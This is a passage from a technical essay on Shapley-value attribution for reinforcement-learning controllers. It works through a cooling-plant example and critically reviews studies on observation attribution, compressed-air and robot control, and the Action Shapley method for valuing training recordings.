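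The same thing happens in the cooling plant if two of its readings tend to rise together. Suppose the controller sets the pump to 0.40 when the inlet water is hot and 0.10 when it is cool, and ignores the outdoor temperature. Each temperature is high half the time, and they are both high or both low 80% of the time. At noon both are high.

| Known observations | Pump setting, conditional | Pump setting, marginal |
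|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inlet temperature | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Outdoor temperature | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With conditional replacement, the inlet temperature gets a share of 0.105 and the outdoor temperature gets 0.045. With marginal replacement, they get 0.15 and 0. The pump's setting would not change if the outdoor sensor failed, so an engineer looking for the cause of a strange setting needs the marginal shares. The conditional shares measure how much each reading reveals about the pump's setting.

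*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the inputs are independent. Researchers disagree about which to use when the inputs are correlated. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" in this case because it treats correlation as causation. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because marginal replacement can create impossible states, and a policy's response to those is hard to interpret. They add that a neural network usually makes some use of every input, so few observations should receive zero attribution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. For finding which observations moved the pump, marginal replacement is the better starting point, provided that the analyst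 checks for combinations of readings that the plant could never produce.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) explains a controller that uses a robot arm to move a lever to a chosen angle. The controller takes eight observations and outputs four action components, which move the shoulder, elbow and wrist and open or close the gripper. Each action component gets its own set of Shapley values for the observations. The observations overlap because the joint angles largely determine how far the hand is from the lever.

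KernelSHAP, a widely used method with marginal replacement, gave most credit to the distances. While the robot was pulling the lever, the horizontal and vertical distances made up more than half of the total size of the shares for the shoulder, elbow and gripper. The other method, causal SHAP, counts an observation's physical effects on other observations. Bending the elbow changes the hand's distance from the lever, so some of the distance's credit goes to the elbow's angle instead. With this method, the joint angles generally received more credit than the distances.

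Remman and colleagues favour the causal version because it agrees better with human intuition, but that agreement does not show that it is accurate. Oddly, the causal version gave the lever's angle the lowest share overall at the moment when the robot grasped the lever, although a robot can hardly grasp a lever without knowing where it is. The software also required a strict causal order that included some false links, such as an effect of the arm's joints on the gripper. KernelSHAP still shows more directly which numbers the network responds to, while the causal version is closer to what an engineer means by asking which part of the arm mattered.

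### A test on six control tasks

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested observation attribution on controllers with two to eight action components. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to controllers for traffic lights, power grids and car speed, but it wasn't clear how to combine an observation's shares across several outputs or whether the result was related to performance.

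They used KernelSHAP, which runs the policy on many random coalitions of observations and fills in the missing ones from a set of recorded states, called the background data. It then fits a linear formula to the policy's outputs, with one coefficient per observation and extra weight on very small and very large coalitions. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

In their first experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues measured how much background data this takes. They recorded ten episodes per task, which gave 10,000 states for each robot and about 1,700 for a simulated moon lander. They reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 states by random sampling or by clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. The shares from 1,000 background states served as the reference.

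Five or more background states were enough for a rough answer, with an error well below the normal variation of the shares themselves. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ background states, as sampling errors usually do. Clustering was more accurate on every task. According to the fitted curves, 20 sampled states give an error of about 0.063 standard deviations of the action on a swimming robot, and 20 cluster centres give 0.013. For the four-legged "ant", the errors are 0.062 and 0.033. Clustering adds only seconds to a Shapley calculation that can take hours.

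These figures show how closely a small background set reproduces the results of a large one. They don't show that marginal replacement was appropriate, since the large-set reference used it too. A cluster centre is also an average of several states, so it can represent an impossible posture even if each of those states is possible.

The second experiment compared the shares with performance. Engelhardt and colleagues defined the importance of observation $j$ for a controller with $A$ action components as

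$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}\big|\right),$$

where $\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}$ is the observation's share of component $i$ in state $n$, and $\sigma(a_i)$ is the standard deviation of that component. The formula takes the average size of the observation's shares, ignoring signs, divides it by how much the component normally varies, and averages over the components. Without the division, a component with a wide range would dominate.

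They then "blinded" each controller to one observation at a time by fixing that observation at its average value, and ran 100 episodes. If an observation's importance reflects its effect on performance, hiding a more important one should result in a lower return, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

| Task | Observations | Action components | Correlation of importance with return |
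|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Moon lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

The relationship between an observation's importance and the return when it is hidden is strong for the swimmer and the lander. For the cheetah, importance accounts for only 28% of the variation in return, and hiding many of the low-importance observations lowered the return more than hiding some high-importance ones.

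Hiding any single observation ruined the hopper's controller, so importance could not be used to predict which observations it could do without. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new hoppers that each lacked one observation from the start. Eight of the eleven reached a return of roughly 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. Most of the observations were therefore not essential to the task, although the original controller depended on all of them.

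Videos of the other robots' worst cases showed a similar problem. When a supposedly unimportant observation turned out to matter, the robot had usually fallen over or left the range of postures that the simulator allows. An observation may shift a torque only slightly and still prevent a fall. The Shapley values could be exactly right in such a case, because their payoff is the torque, not the return.

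Hiding one observation at a time also fails to reveal redundancy, just as removing one of six interchangeable fans does. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several observations together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone did little harm.

Without the angle of the swimmer's front tip, the controller did very well in some episodes and very badly in others, a split that an average return would have hidden. The controller still received the tip's turning speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it could not distinguish one end from the other. When it chose the action for the wrong end, the swimmer stopped moving.

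The importance formula gives every action component equal weight, including those that hardly affect the return, and the experiment didn't address this weakness. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it worse, because a valve that varies by 0.01 then counts as much as a fan that varies by 0.3. An analyst could instead weight each component by the typical size of its component attribution, so that observations get credit mainly for moving the components that affect the return. This would be easy to test on the same six tasks.

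Averaging over action components can also hide which one an observation affects. The sideways speed of the swimmer's tip had a large effect on one of its two rotors and little on the other. Engelhardt and colleagues use the same example to warn against reading too much into sudden changes. The speed was important throughout, and its share of the first rotor's torque swung from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps only because the torque had changed direction.

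### Compressed air and a running robot

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied SHAP to a controller for a tool factory's compressed-air supply. The system has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. They trained the controller with PPO in a simulation built from two weeks of factory measurements. On a representative day of recorded demand, the trained controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one, mainly by keeping the pressure lower.

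The controller observes the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current level of each compressor. Pressure had the largest average share in every set-up, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure raised the compressors' output and high pressure lowered it, as it should. In a single-compressor example from Bezold and colleagues, pressure had a share of 0.374, meaning that the reading raised the compressor's setting by 37.4% of its maximum.

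Two other checks support these results. The policy's gradients gave much the same ranking, although in one set-up SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the first forecast value and the gradients did not. Bezold and colleagues also fixed the pressure and raised the forecast demand from zero to far beyond what the compressors could supply. At lower pressures, the output rose with demand, in steps as more compressors came on. A controller stopped after five rounds of training had a very different ranking, with a compressor's level at the top. That ranking is a fair description of a bad controller, so an implausible ranking can indicate a fault in the controller and not only in the method.

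With three compressors, however, the payoff was the sum of all the settings. By linearity, an observation's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the separate settings, and those shares can cancel. A reading that raises one compressor's setting by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3 gets a share of zero, although it shifts work from one machine to the other. Bezold and colleagues found small shares for the compressors' own levels and left open whether these inputs matter so little. Computing a separate set of shares for each compressor would help to settle this.

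A study of a running robot kept the components apart but separated the moments too. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained the simulated cheetah with TD3. They recorded 5,000 steps and grouped them into ten phases, such as flying through the air or landing on the front leg. For every phase, they fitted a model that writes each of the six torques as a sum of separate functions of the 17 observations:

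$$a_i \approx b_i + \sum_j f_{ij}(s_j).$$

Shapley values follow directly from such an additive model, although the method doesn't use them. With marginal replacement, observation $j$'s share of torque $i$ is $f_{ij}(s_j)$ minus its average. As with an additive critic, this can be computed without evaluating coalitions because each term depends on only one input.

The observations that mattered changed from phase to phase. In the air, the height of the body strongly influenced the joints. When the front leg landed, the angle of the front thigh became more important, and the controller acted mainly through the front foot. After one airborne phase, the robot went straight into its next stride about half the time and otherwise made an extra landing and jump. Before the extra jump, how fast the body was tilting had a much larger effect on the torques. Yasui and colleagues argue that averaging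 over the whole run would have diluted this effect. Such dilution could be one reason why overall importance tracked the cheetah's return so loosely in the 2024 test.

The fitted models explained between 61% and 90% of the variation in the torques, with the lowest figure in the landing phase. An additive model can't represent torques that depend on two observations jointly. The comparison also doesn't prove that the tilting speed causes the extra jump, because Yasui and colleagues sorted the steps by what happened next. Changing the tilting speed that the controller receives without changing the robot's actual motion would test that.

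### Unchosen actions and simpler policies

To explain why a controller chose one action over another, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, use the difference in value between the two actions as the payoff. In a small grid where the best move from one corner is to the right, the row's share of the value is 3.2 for moving either right or up, while the column's share is 7.8 for moving right and 5.8 for moving up. The row's share of the difference is therefore 0 and the column's is 2, so the preference for moving right comes entirely from the column.

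By linearity, these "counterfactual Shapley values" are the differences between two ordinary lists of Shapley values, but they are easier to read. For the cooling plant, the two actions could differ only in the pump. Shi and colleagues tested only small problems with few possible moves, and they trained a separate policy for every subset of observations, which would mean 131,072 policies for the cheetah's 17 observations.

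Another approach is to replace the controller with a simpler one that people can read. In ReShap, Qian and colleagues fit decision trees and two kinds of regression to a trained controller's recorded choices. On Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as the original controllers trained with PPO and DQN. Linear regression earned 64% of the PPO controller's return and 42% of the DQN controller's, and almost nothing on a game with 18 actions. This method treats an action's number as a quantity, so a state halfway between action 3 and action 7 gets action 5, which may be an unrelated move.

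Substitutes that copied more of the controller's choices didn't always earn a better return. On the moon lander, one tree agreed with the original controller in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned almost twice the original's return. Qian and colleagues computed Shapley values only as an explanation, not to build the substitutes, so a substitute's good return doesn't show that the Shapley values are accurate.

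### From a reading to a result

Observation attribution and component attribution together can trace a result back to a sensor. Suppose the cooling controller sets the fan based on the outdoor temperature and the pump based on the inlet temperature, and always keeps the valve at 0.80. The table uses marginal replacement for the observations and idle settings for the components.

| | Fan | Pump | Valve |
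|---|---|---|---|
| Average setting | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Share of the outdoor temperature | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the inlet temperature | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Setting at noon | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of the \$11 saving | \$7 | \$3 | \$1 |

The pump contributed \$3 to the saving, and its setting was above average because the inlet water was hot. The valve's setting never changes, so no observation moved it, but it still contributed \$1.

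The \$3 compares the pump with idling, so it is not the value of the inlet reading, which only raised the pump's setting from an average of 0.25 to 0.40. To value the reading, the analyst can replace it in the controller's input while the water in the plant stays as hot as it was. Half the time the replacement is a cool reading, and the controller sets the pump to 0.10. Otherwise the setting stays at 0.40. If idle means zero and the saving rises linearly with the pump's setting, then with the fan and valve at their noon settings the payoff is \$15 with the pump idle, \$16.50 at 0.10 and \$21 at 0.40. The average payoff with the reading replaced is \$18.75, so the correct reading was worth \$2.25.

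SVERL uses a separate "outcome game", whose payoff is the expected return, because an observation can change the action without changing the return. At the car's first junction, the arrow makes it turn right, but the road to the left is just as short, so the arrow's share of the return is zero. The inlet reading would also have a share of zero if the fan were idle at noon, because the pump saves nothing when no air is moving.

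## Valuing the actions a world model is trained on

A controller trained inside a world model depends on the recordings the model learned from. Someone planning new measurements at a cooling plant will want to know which earlier recordings were useful. To answer this with Shapley values, we can treat each recording as a player, as *Action Shapley* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2026) does.

Action Shapley values the recordings used to train a world model. In the cooling study, the players are twelve recordings, each a day of processor temperatures measured once a minute while the cooler and the pump stayed at one fixed pair of settings, such as 25 °C and 7 psi. To find the payoff $U(d)$ of a set $d$ of recordings, one trains a world model on them, trains a controller with that model, and adds up the controller's rewards. The recording made at 25 °C and 7 psi gets a single value that is not split between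 the temperature and the pressure, so despite its name, the method does not divide an action among its components.

### Removing recordings until the controller fails

The value of recording $k$, out of a collection $D$ of $n$ recordings, is

$$\phi_k = C_f \sum_{d \subseteq D \setminus \{k\}} \frac{U(d \cup \{k\}) - U(d)}{\binom{n-1}{|d|}}.$$

This is the ordinary Shapley value when $C_f = 1/n$. Ghosh and Dutta call $C_f$ an empirical constant and require only the null-player property, symmetry and linearity, so the values need not add up to any particular total.

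The algorithm starts with the largest sets of recordings and works down. For each recording $k$, it first compares a controller trained on everything with one trained on everything except $k$. It then drops one more recording, in every possible way, and compares again with and without $k$. A controller that never reaches its target has failed and gets no reward figure. The search for $k$ ends after a fixed number of failures at one size (one failure in all five case studies). The cut-off cardinality of $k$ is one more than the size of $d$ at which the search ended. The global cut-off is the largest cut-off of any recording, and is supposed to be the number of recordings that a working controller needs. If leaving out $k$ alone causes a failure, $k$ is "indispensable" and gets no value.

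In one study, the controller chooses the number of processors and the memory of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and has to bring its median processor load below 90%. The five recordings cover machines from 2 processors and 2 GB up to 8 processors and 32 GB. *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2022), an earlier treatment of the same problem, gives the median loads, from the smallest machine to the largest, as 95%, 95.5%, 99.5%, 100% and 72.5%. Only the largest machine meets the target, so its recording is indispensable as the model's only example of success. The recordings of the next two largest machines are also indispensable. The two smallest machines behave almost alike, and the controller can do without either one.

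Ghosh and Dutta estimate the saving in computation as $1 - 2^{\theta}/2^{n}$, where $\theta$ is the global cut-off and $n$ is the number of recordings. This gives 99.9% for their largest study, with 15 recordings and a cut-off of 5. But the search starts from the largest sets, so if no set of five or more recordings failed, the algorithm trained controllers on 30,827 of the 32,768 possible sets, a saving of about 6%. The count in the 2022 paper is correct. With five recordings and a cut-off of four, only six of the 32 sets need to be tried, a saving of 81%, where the newer formula gives 50%.

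The printed algorithm also doesn't reproduce all the reported cut-offs. If one recording is indispensable, every other recording's search should end at the second step, when the algorithm first tries sets without the indispensable one. With six recordings, the cut-off would then be at least five, but the database study has one indispensable recording and a cut-off of four. Perhaps the actual search kept indispensable recordings in every set.

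### The five case studies

Besides choosing a virtual machine's size, the controllers balance a machine's load, choose a database's processors and memory, manage a distributed database on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many computers), and cool a test data centre. Ghosh and Dutta select as many training recordings as the cut-off allows, including any indispensable ones, and choose the set with the highest average value. The table compares the resulting controllers' rewards, where closer to zero is better.

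| Study | Recordings | Cut-off | Highest-valued set | Lowest-valued set | All recordings | Random sets that did better than the highest-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 5 | 4 | −21.9 | −30.4 | −37.7 | – |
| Load balancing | 5 | 3 | −8.49 | −23.2 | −9.1 | 5 of 100 |
| Database | 6 | 4 | −2.42 | −21 | – | 31 of 100 |
| Kubernetes | 15 | 5 | −499 | −621 | −561.4 | 125 of 750 |
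| Cooling | 12 | 6 | −119 | −211 | −205.1 | 9 of 250 |

The highest-valued set did better than the lowest-valued one in all five studies. Ghosh and Dutta also report gains over training on all the data in four of them, but give no such figure for the database. The negative reward shrank by about 42% for the virtual machine and for cooling, 11% for Kubernetes and 7% for load balancing. They report each reward as a single number, without a range across training runs, so the 7% gain could be due to chance.

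Surprisingly, less data helps. In the 2022 paper, Ghosh and Dutta suggest that uneven spacing between the recorded settings may be one reason. The two smallest machines differ by 2 GB, while the two largest differ by 4 processors and 16 GB.

The comparison for the virtual machine is not an independent test. Leaving out the smallest machine's recording changes the reward from −37.7 to −21.9, so its leave-one-out contribution is −15.8, and the next machine's is −7.3. The published Action Shapley values are −3.96 and −1.84, almost exactly a quarter of these. The search apparently stopped after one comparison per recording, and the published values are leave-one-out differences multiplied by a constant. The set without the smallest machine's recording has the highest average value because it had already earned the highest reward.

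A similar problem affects load balancing and Kubernetes, where no recording is indispensable. If the algorithm ran as printed, it had scored every set of the cut-off size before it stopped. An engineer could then pick the set with the best reward instead of averaging values to guess the best set. On Kubernetes there are 3,003 sets of five, and one in six of the random selections did better than the set chosen by averaging.

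Even exact Shapley values can mislead, because they are averages. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why choosing the highest-valued training examples for a classifier sometimes works no better than choosing at random. Two examples can have the same value but different strengths, and adding up values ignores whether the chosen examples duplicate one another. Tian and colleagues instead compute Shapley values for simpler payoffs, such as whether the classifier gets one test case right, and combine them so that duplicated strengths count for less.

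Ghosh and Dutta also leave it unclear where the rewards come from. They define a policy's performance as its expected reward in a world model, and they don't describe running all the finished controllers on the same real equipment. If each controller was scored in its own model, a recording could get a high value by making the model overestimate the reward.

### What stopping at failures does to the Shapley properties

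Shapley's theorem requires a payoff for every coalition, but the failed coalitions here have none. Game theorists call such a game partially defined. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, gives a six-player example where the payoffs of coalitions with three or four members are unknown. One extension of the Shapley value assumes that membership makes no difference at the unknown sizes, and gives player 1 a share of 41 out of 120. But if merging two separate groups never lowers their total payoff, the missing payoffs can take only one set of values, and player 1's Shapley value is 62.

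Action Shapley uses only comparisons in which both controllers succeed. This preserves the null-player property, since a recording that never changes the reward still gets zero. Symmetry can fail, however, because the algorithm keeps the differences it has already added at the size where it stops. Two equally useful recordings have the same cut-off, but the algorithm may reach a failure immediately for one and only after several successful comparisons for the other. Their values can then differ because of the order in which the comparisons are made.

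Linearity can fail too. Suppose one payoff measures speed, another measures cost, and some sets give a controller that meets only the cost target. The sum of the payoffs is missing whenever either payoff is missing, so the search for the sum can stop earlier than the search for cost alone. The values for speed and cost then may not add up to the value for the sum.

As for efficiency, suppose that $C_f = 1/n$, that every search stops at the same size, and that no comparisons from the failing size remain in the values. The marginal contributions then cancel from one size to the next, which leaves

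$$\sum_k \phi_k = U(D) - \bar U_\theta,$$

where $\bar U_\theta$ is the average reward over all sets of $\theta$ recordings. The values divide the gain from using all the data instead of a random set of the cut-off size. A different positive $C_f$ changes the size of the total but not its sign.

This gives a rough check on the published numbers. The fifteen SAC-PID values for Kubernetes add up to −0.29, so training on all the data should be about as good as training on an average set of five. Training on all the data earned −561.4, roughly midway between the highest- and lowest-valued sets, as expected. In the cooling study, all twelve values are positive, so training on all the data should beat training on an average set of six. Yet it earned −205.1, close to the −211 of the lowest-valued set and far below the −119 of the highest. The cooling values and rewards can both be right only if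 many sets of six did worse than −211, or if comparisons among smaller sets raised the values.

How failures are treated can even reverse a value's sign. In the 2022 version of the virtual-machine study, the reward was minus the number of steps needed to reach the target, with a limit of 400 steps. Training on all five recordings gave a reward of −21, leaving out the smallest machine's recording gave −13, and leaving out the next smallest machine's gave −16. If every other set counts as a failure, a recording's value can have one sign under Action Shapley's rule and the opposite sign under an ordinary Shapley calculation in which a failure is worth −400.

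| Recording | Search stops at failures | Failures count as −400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 processors, 2 GB | −1.6 | 17.6 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | −1.0 | 18.35 |
| Each of the other three | No value | 114.35 |

Under the first rule, the two small recordings are harmful because the controller does better when either one is missing. Under the second, they are useful because the three indispensable recordings need a fourth, and either small one will do. The first column is the right one for choosing which of the five recordings to drop, while the second is right for building a set from nothing and also gives the indispensable recordings a value.

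Other methods for large games also skip coalitions, but for different reasons. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a common shortcut for valuing training data, which is to add examples one by one and stop when further additions make almost no difference, so the skipped contributions are close to zero. Action Shapley skips the small sets, where one recording can decide whether the controller works at all. In *A Partially Defined Game with Payments*, Masuya (2024) charges a fee for examining each larger size of coalition and derives a stopping rule from axioms. The search ends once a coalition of the size just examined is worth at least as much as the full coalition after fees. For choosing training data, this is a more natural stopping point than the first failure, because it means a smaller set is already sufficient.

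### Other algorithms and other world models

Ghosh and Dutta call their metric "agnostic" to the learning algorithm and the world model. This is true in the sense that the formula accepts any procedure that turns recordings into a reward, but a recording's value could still change with the procedure. Their evidence on this is a comparison of two algorithms, SAC-PID and PPO-PID. The table shows the highest and lowest values in each study.

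| Study | Highest: SAC-PID | Highest: PPO-PID | Lowest: SAC-PID | Lowest: PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | −1.84 | −1.81 | −3.96 | −3.90 |
| Load balancing | 8.31 | 8.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Database | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Kubernetes | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.16 | −1.17 |
| Cooling | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In every study, the same recording ranks first under both algorithms, and the same one ranks last. The two values for each recording differ by at most 0.08, except for the Kubernetes recording with a write rate of one million and ten threads, which has a value of −0.7 under SAC-PID and 0.68 under PPO-PID. Ghosh and Dutta nevertheless describe the results as congruent. The 0.68 may be a misprint for −0.68, because the other two ten-thread recordings have negative values under both algorithms. If 0.68 is correct, the recording is among the three worst under SAC-PID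 and second best under PPO-PID, and the selection rule would choose a different set of five.

The close agreement is less impressive once one looks at the controllers. Both algorithms use the update rule of a PID controller, a standard industrial design that adjusts a setting according to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The printed rule is

$$a_i = a_{i-1} + k_p\,e + k_i\,\delta t\,e + k_d\,\frac{e}{\delta t},$$

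where $e$ is the gap between the target and the measurement, $\delta t$ is the time step, and the three $k$'s are the coefficients to learn. In this version, all three terms are multiples of the current error. With a fixed time step they merge into a single number times $e$, so SAC and PPO have only to find how big a step to take for a given error. Two algorithms with so little to decide could easily end up with the same controller, and it would be strange if their recordings then had different values.

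*Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the learning algorithm can affect the value of data in a simple linear system. The researchers computed Shapley values for 50 recorded runs, using the trained controller's performance as the payoff, and measured how evenly each run explored the system's possible directions of movement. Under a basic learning algorithm, runs that explored more evenly tended to have lower values, with a correlation of −0.38. After the researchers rescaled the state so that every direction varied equally, the correlation was +0.29. Their explanation for the negative correlation is that uneven runs give noisier updates, which help the basic algorithm escape from poor solutions. The runs trained the policy directly, without a world model, so the result does not prove that Action Shapley values would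 also change with the algorithm, but it does show that a convincing test needs algorithms that learn in different ways.

The same experiments give some support for concentrating the search on large sets. When Li and colleagues removed the fifth of the runs with the lowest Shapley values, the controller's return fell from about −16,000 to −222,000. Removing the lowest fifth by leave-one-out gave −49,000, and removing a random fifth gave −37,000. They attribute the Shapley result to averaging over sets of all sizes, although the decision concerned only the full set. Action Shapley's early stopping brings it closer to leave-one-out, but leave-one-out also did no better than random removal in this test.

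There is less evidence about the world model, because the 2026 paper uses only one type, a radial basis function network, which makes predictions by comparing an input with a set of reference points. In 2022, Ghosh and Dutta used a linear time-series method on the same virtual-machine problem and found the same three indispensable recordings, the same cut-off of four and the same order for the other two. This agreement supports the method, but two recordings would fall in the same order half the time by chance, and an explanation as simple as "only one machine met the target" would hold under almost any model.

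A later version of *Action Shapley*, for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, has a more cautious abstract. It drops the word "agnostic", lists four areas of application instead of five, and states that the selected data "often" beat the full data set. It also reports using up to 67% less data, which matches the Kubernetes study's reduction from 15 recordings to 5.

### The cooling recordings

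The cooling study varies a temperature and a pump setting, as an ordinary plant controller does, and its twelve recordings cover every combination of the settings tested. The published values may therefore appear to show how much each component contributes. The table arranges the SAC-PID values by setting and adds the averages, which Ghosh and Dutta do not compute.

| Cooler temperature | 4 psi | 7 psi | 10 psi | Average |
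|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 °C | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 25 °C | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 21 °C | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 17 °C | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Differences between the temperature averages account for about 98% of the variance in the twelve values, and differences between the pressure averages for about 0.5%. The Kubernetes values have a similar pattern, with the number of threads accounting for about 81% of the variance and the write rate for 5%.

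The values only measure how useful it was to have recordings at particular settings. They don't show that the controller's temperature setting matters and its pressure setting doesn't. Suppose pressure strongly affects the processors, and the world model can learn its effect from recordings at any two of the three pressures. The three pressures are then interchangeable as sources of data, so their recordings have equal values, even though a controller that ignored pressure would do badly. The values would also be equal if pressure had no effect.

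A recording can have a high value even if the controller doesn't choose its setting. For example, a recording of overheated processors could be valuable because the model can learn from it what to avoid. Some of the value of the 29 °C recordings may come from the test itself, since every run starts at 29 °C and 4 psi and the model has to be accurate there first. The starting point can't fully explain the values, though, because the recordings at 21 °C have higher values than those at 25 °C.

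Attributing the controller's actions to their components would mean keeping all twelve recordings in the training data and replacing the finished controller's pressure setting instead. The published values do not include this comparison. The printed update rule also does not specify whether the controller chooses the two settings separately. Unless each setting has its own coefficients, the rule adds the same number to both, so raising one by a degree also raises the other by one psi.

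Recordings can also be the players when explaining a policy's choices, provided the payoff is a choice and not the total reward. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, re-examined a method of this kind, which attributes an agent's decisions to groups of the runs it saw in training. For the cooling controller, the payoff would be the pressure it sets at noon after training on each set of recordings. The Shapley values would be in psi and would show which recordings led it to run the pump harder, but not whether that was a good idea.

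## What the attribution shows about the policy

The pump's share of \$3 at noon describes a consequence of running the pump, which raised the predicted saving compared with idling. The Shapley calculation alone doesn't establish that the controller chose to run the pump because of those \$3.

### From value to choice

The claim is safest when the controller picks the action that its critic scores highest, as DecQN does. If such a critic learned that the pump added nothing, its scores would no longer favour running the pump. Even then, the choice depends on the differences between payoffs rather than on the Shapley values. In the cooling plant, the controller picks the full action because its payoff of 21 is the highest of the eight combinations. Idling the pump would lower the payoff by 6, to 15, although the pump's Shapley value is only 3. A maximising controller can even choose a component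 with a negative Shapley value, such as the planner's valve at −4.5. If the pump has many speeds, the closest rival to 0.40 may be 0.38, worth two cents less. The pump's Shapley value of \$3 then helps to explain why it isn't idle, but not why it runs at 0.40.

SAC provides a neat case where value and choice coincide. It trains the policy towards one that takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. For this ideal policy,

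$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')}{\alpha}.$$

The critic's Shapley values, divided by the temperature $\alpha$, therefore add up to the log of how much more likely the controller is to take the chosen action than the replacement. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the fan, pump and valve contribute 14, 6 and 2 to this log ratio.

A real SAC policy usually draws each component independently, so its log ratio is a sum with one term per component. In the stochastic policy used earlier, the fan and valve take their chosen settings half the time and the pump two times in three, so the terms are 0 for the fan and valve and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the pump. The fan gets the largest share of the critic's value, yet the policy is equally likely to run it or idle it. The critic's shares and the policy's terms can't match exactly where components interact, but a mismatch this large suggests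 that the critic's values have hardly shaped the policy. The same comparison is possible for any policy that provides probabilities.

TD3 and similar methods use a separate actor network, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that they discard the critic after training. The controller therefore isn't computing the pump's value when it chooses the noon setting, and the critic can explain that setting only through its effect on training. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) explains that this effect comes from the critic's slope with respect to the action. A critic can have nearly correct values but badly wrong slopes. For example, adding a ripple of $0.1\sin(100x)$ to its predictions changes no payoff by more than 0.1, and so no share by more than 0.2, but it changes the slope by up to 10.

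Following the slope uphill also leads only to a nearby peak, which *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) lists among its reasons for doing without an actor. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) found that critics for dexterous manipulation and restricted locomotion have several peaks or sudden jumps, where TD3's actor tends to get stuck. They train several actors and take the proposed action that the critic scores highest. They also learn simpler substitutes for the critic that are easier to climb. This combination found the best action more often. SAC's randomness helps it leave flat regions but doesn't solve the problem. In a small test in *AFU* (2024), fixing the centre of SAC's policy at 0 gave a much lower training loss than SAC reached by itself, so SAC had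 settled on a worse peak.

Suppose that, with the fan and valve at their noon settings, the critic predicts \$15 for an idle pump, a peak of \$21 at 0.40 and a higher peak of \$24 at 0.90. An actor that starts at 0.30 climbs to 0.40 and stays there. The pump's share is still \$3, but the starting point explains the choice of 0.40 better than its value does, since the same critic rates 0.90 higher. An analyst can look for such cases by searching the critic for a better action and reporting the gap

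$$g(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s)),$$

which is at least \$3 here. A gap near zero supports an explanation by value. The search should stay close to actions in the training data, because the critic may overrate unfamiliar ones.

A setting can also be left over from training. The plant's valve always stays at 0.80 and contributes \$1. The controller may have learned that 0.80 works well, it may have copied the setting from the old controller's logs, or its output may never have moved from where training started. The attribution is \$1 in all three cases. One test is whether a setting changes with the component's value. If the pump's value varies between \$0 and \$6 over a week and the controller runs it harder when it is worth more, that is some evidence that the value explains the setting, although hot water could be raising both. A stronger test is to change the simulator so that an open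 valve wastes money, continue training, and see whether the valve closes. If it does, further training responds to the valve's value, but the original 0.80 could still be an accident.

When the critic is wrong, the same number can't explain both why the controller chose an action and what the action achieved. If the pump is worth \$3 according to the critic but nothing in rollouts, the \$3 may explain why training led to a running pump, but the pump achieved nothing. If it is worth nothing according to the critic but \$3 in rollouts, the benefit was probably luck. A critic fitted after a PPO controller has been trained can estimate what the controller's actions are worth but can't have caused them.

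### Predictions and performance

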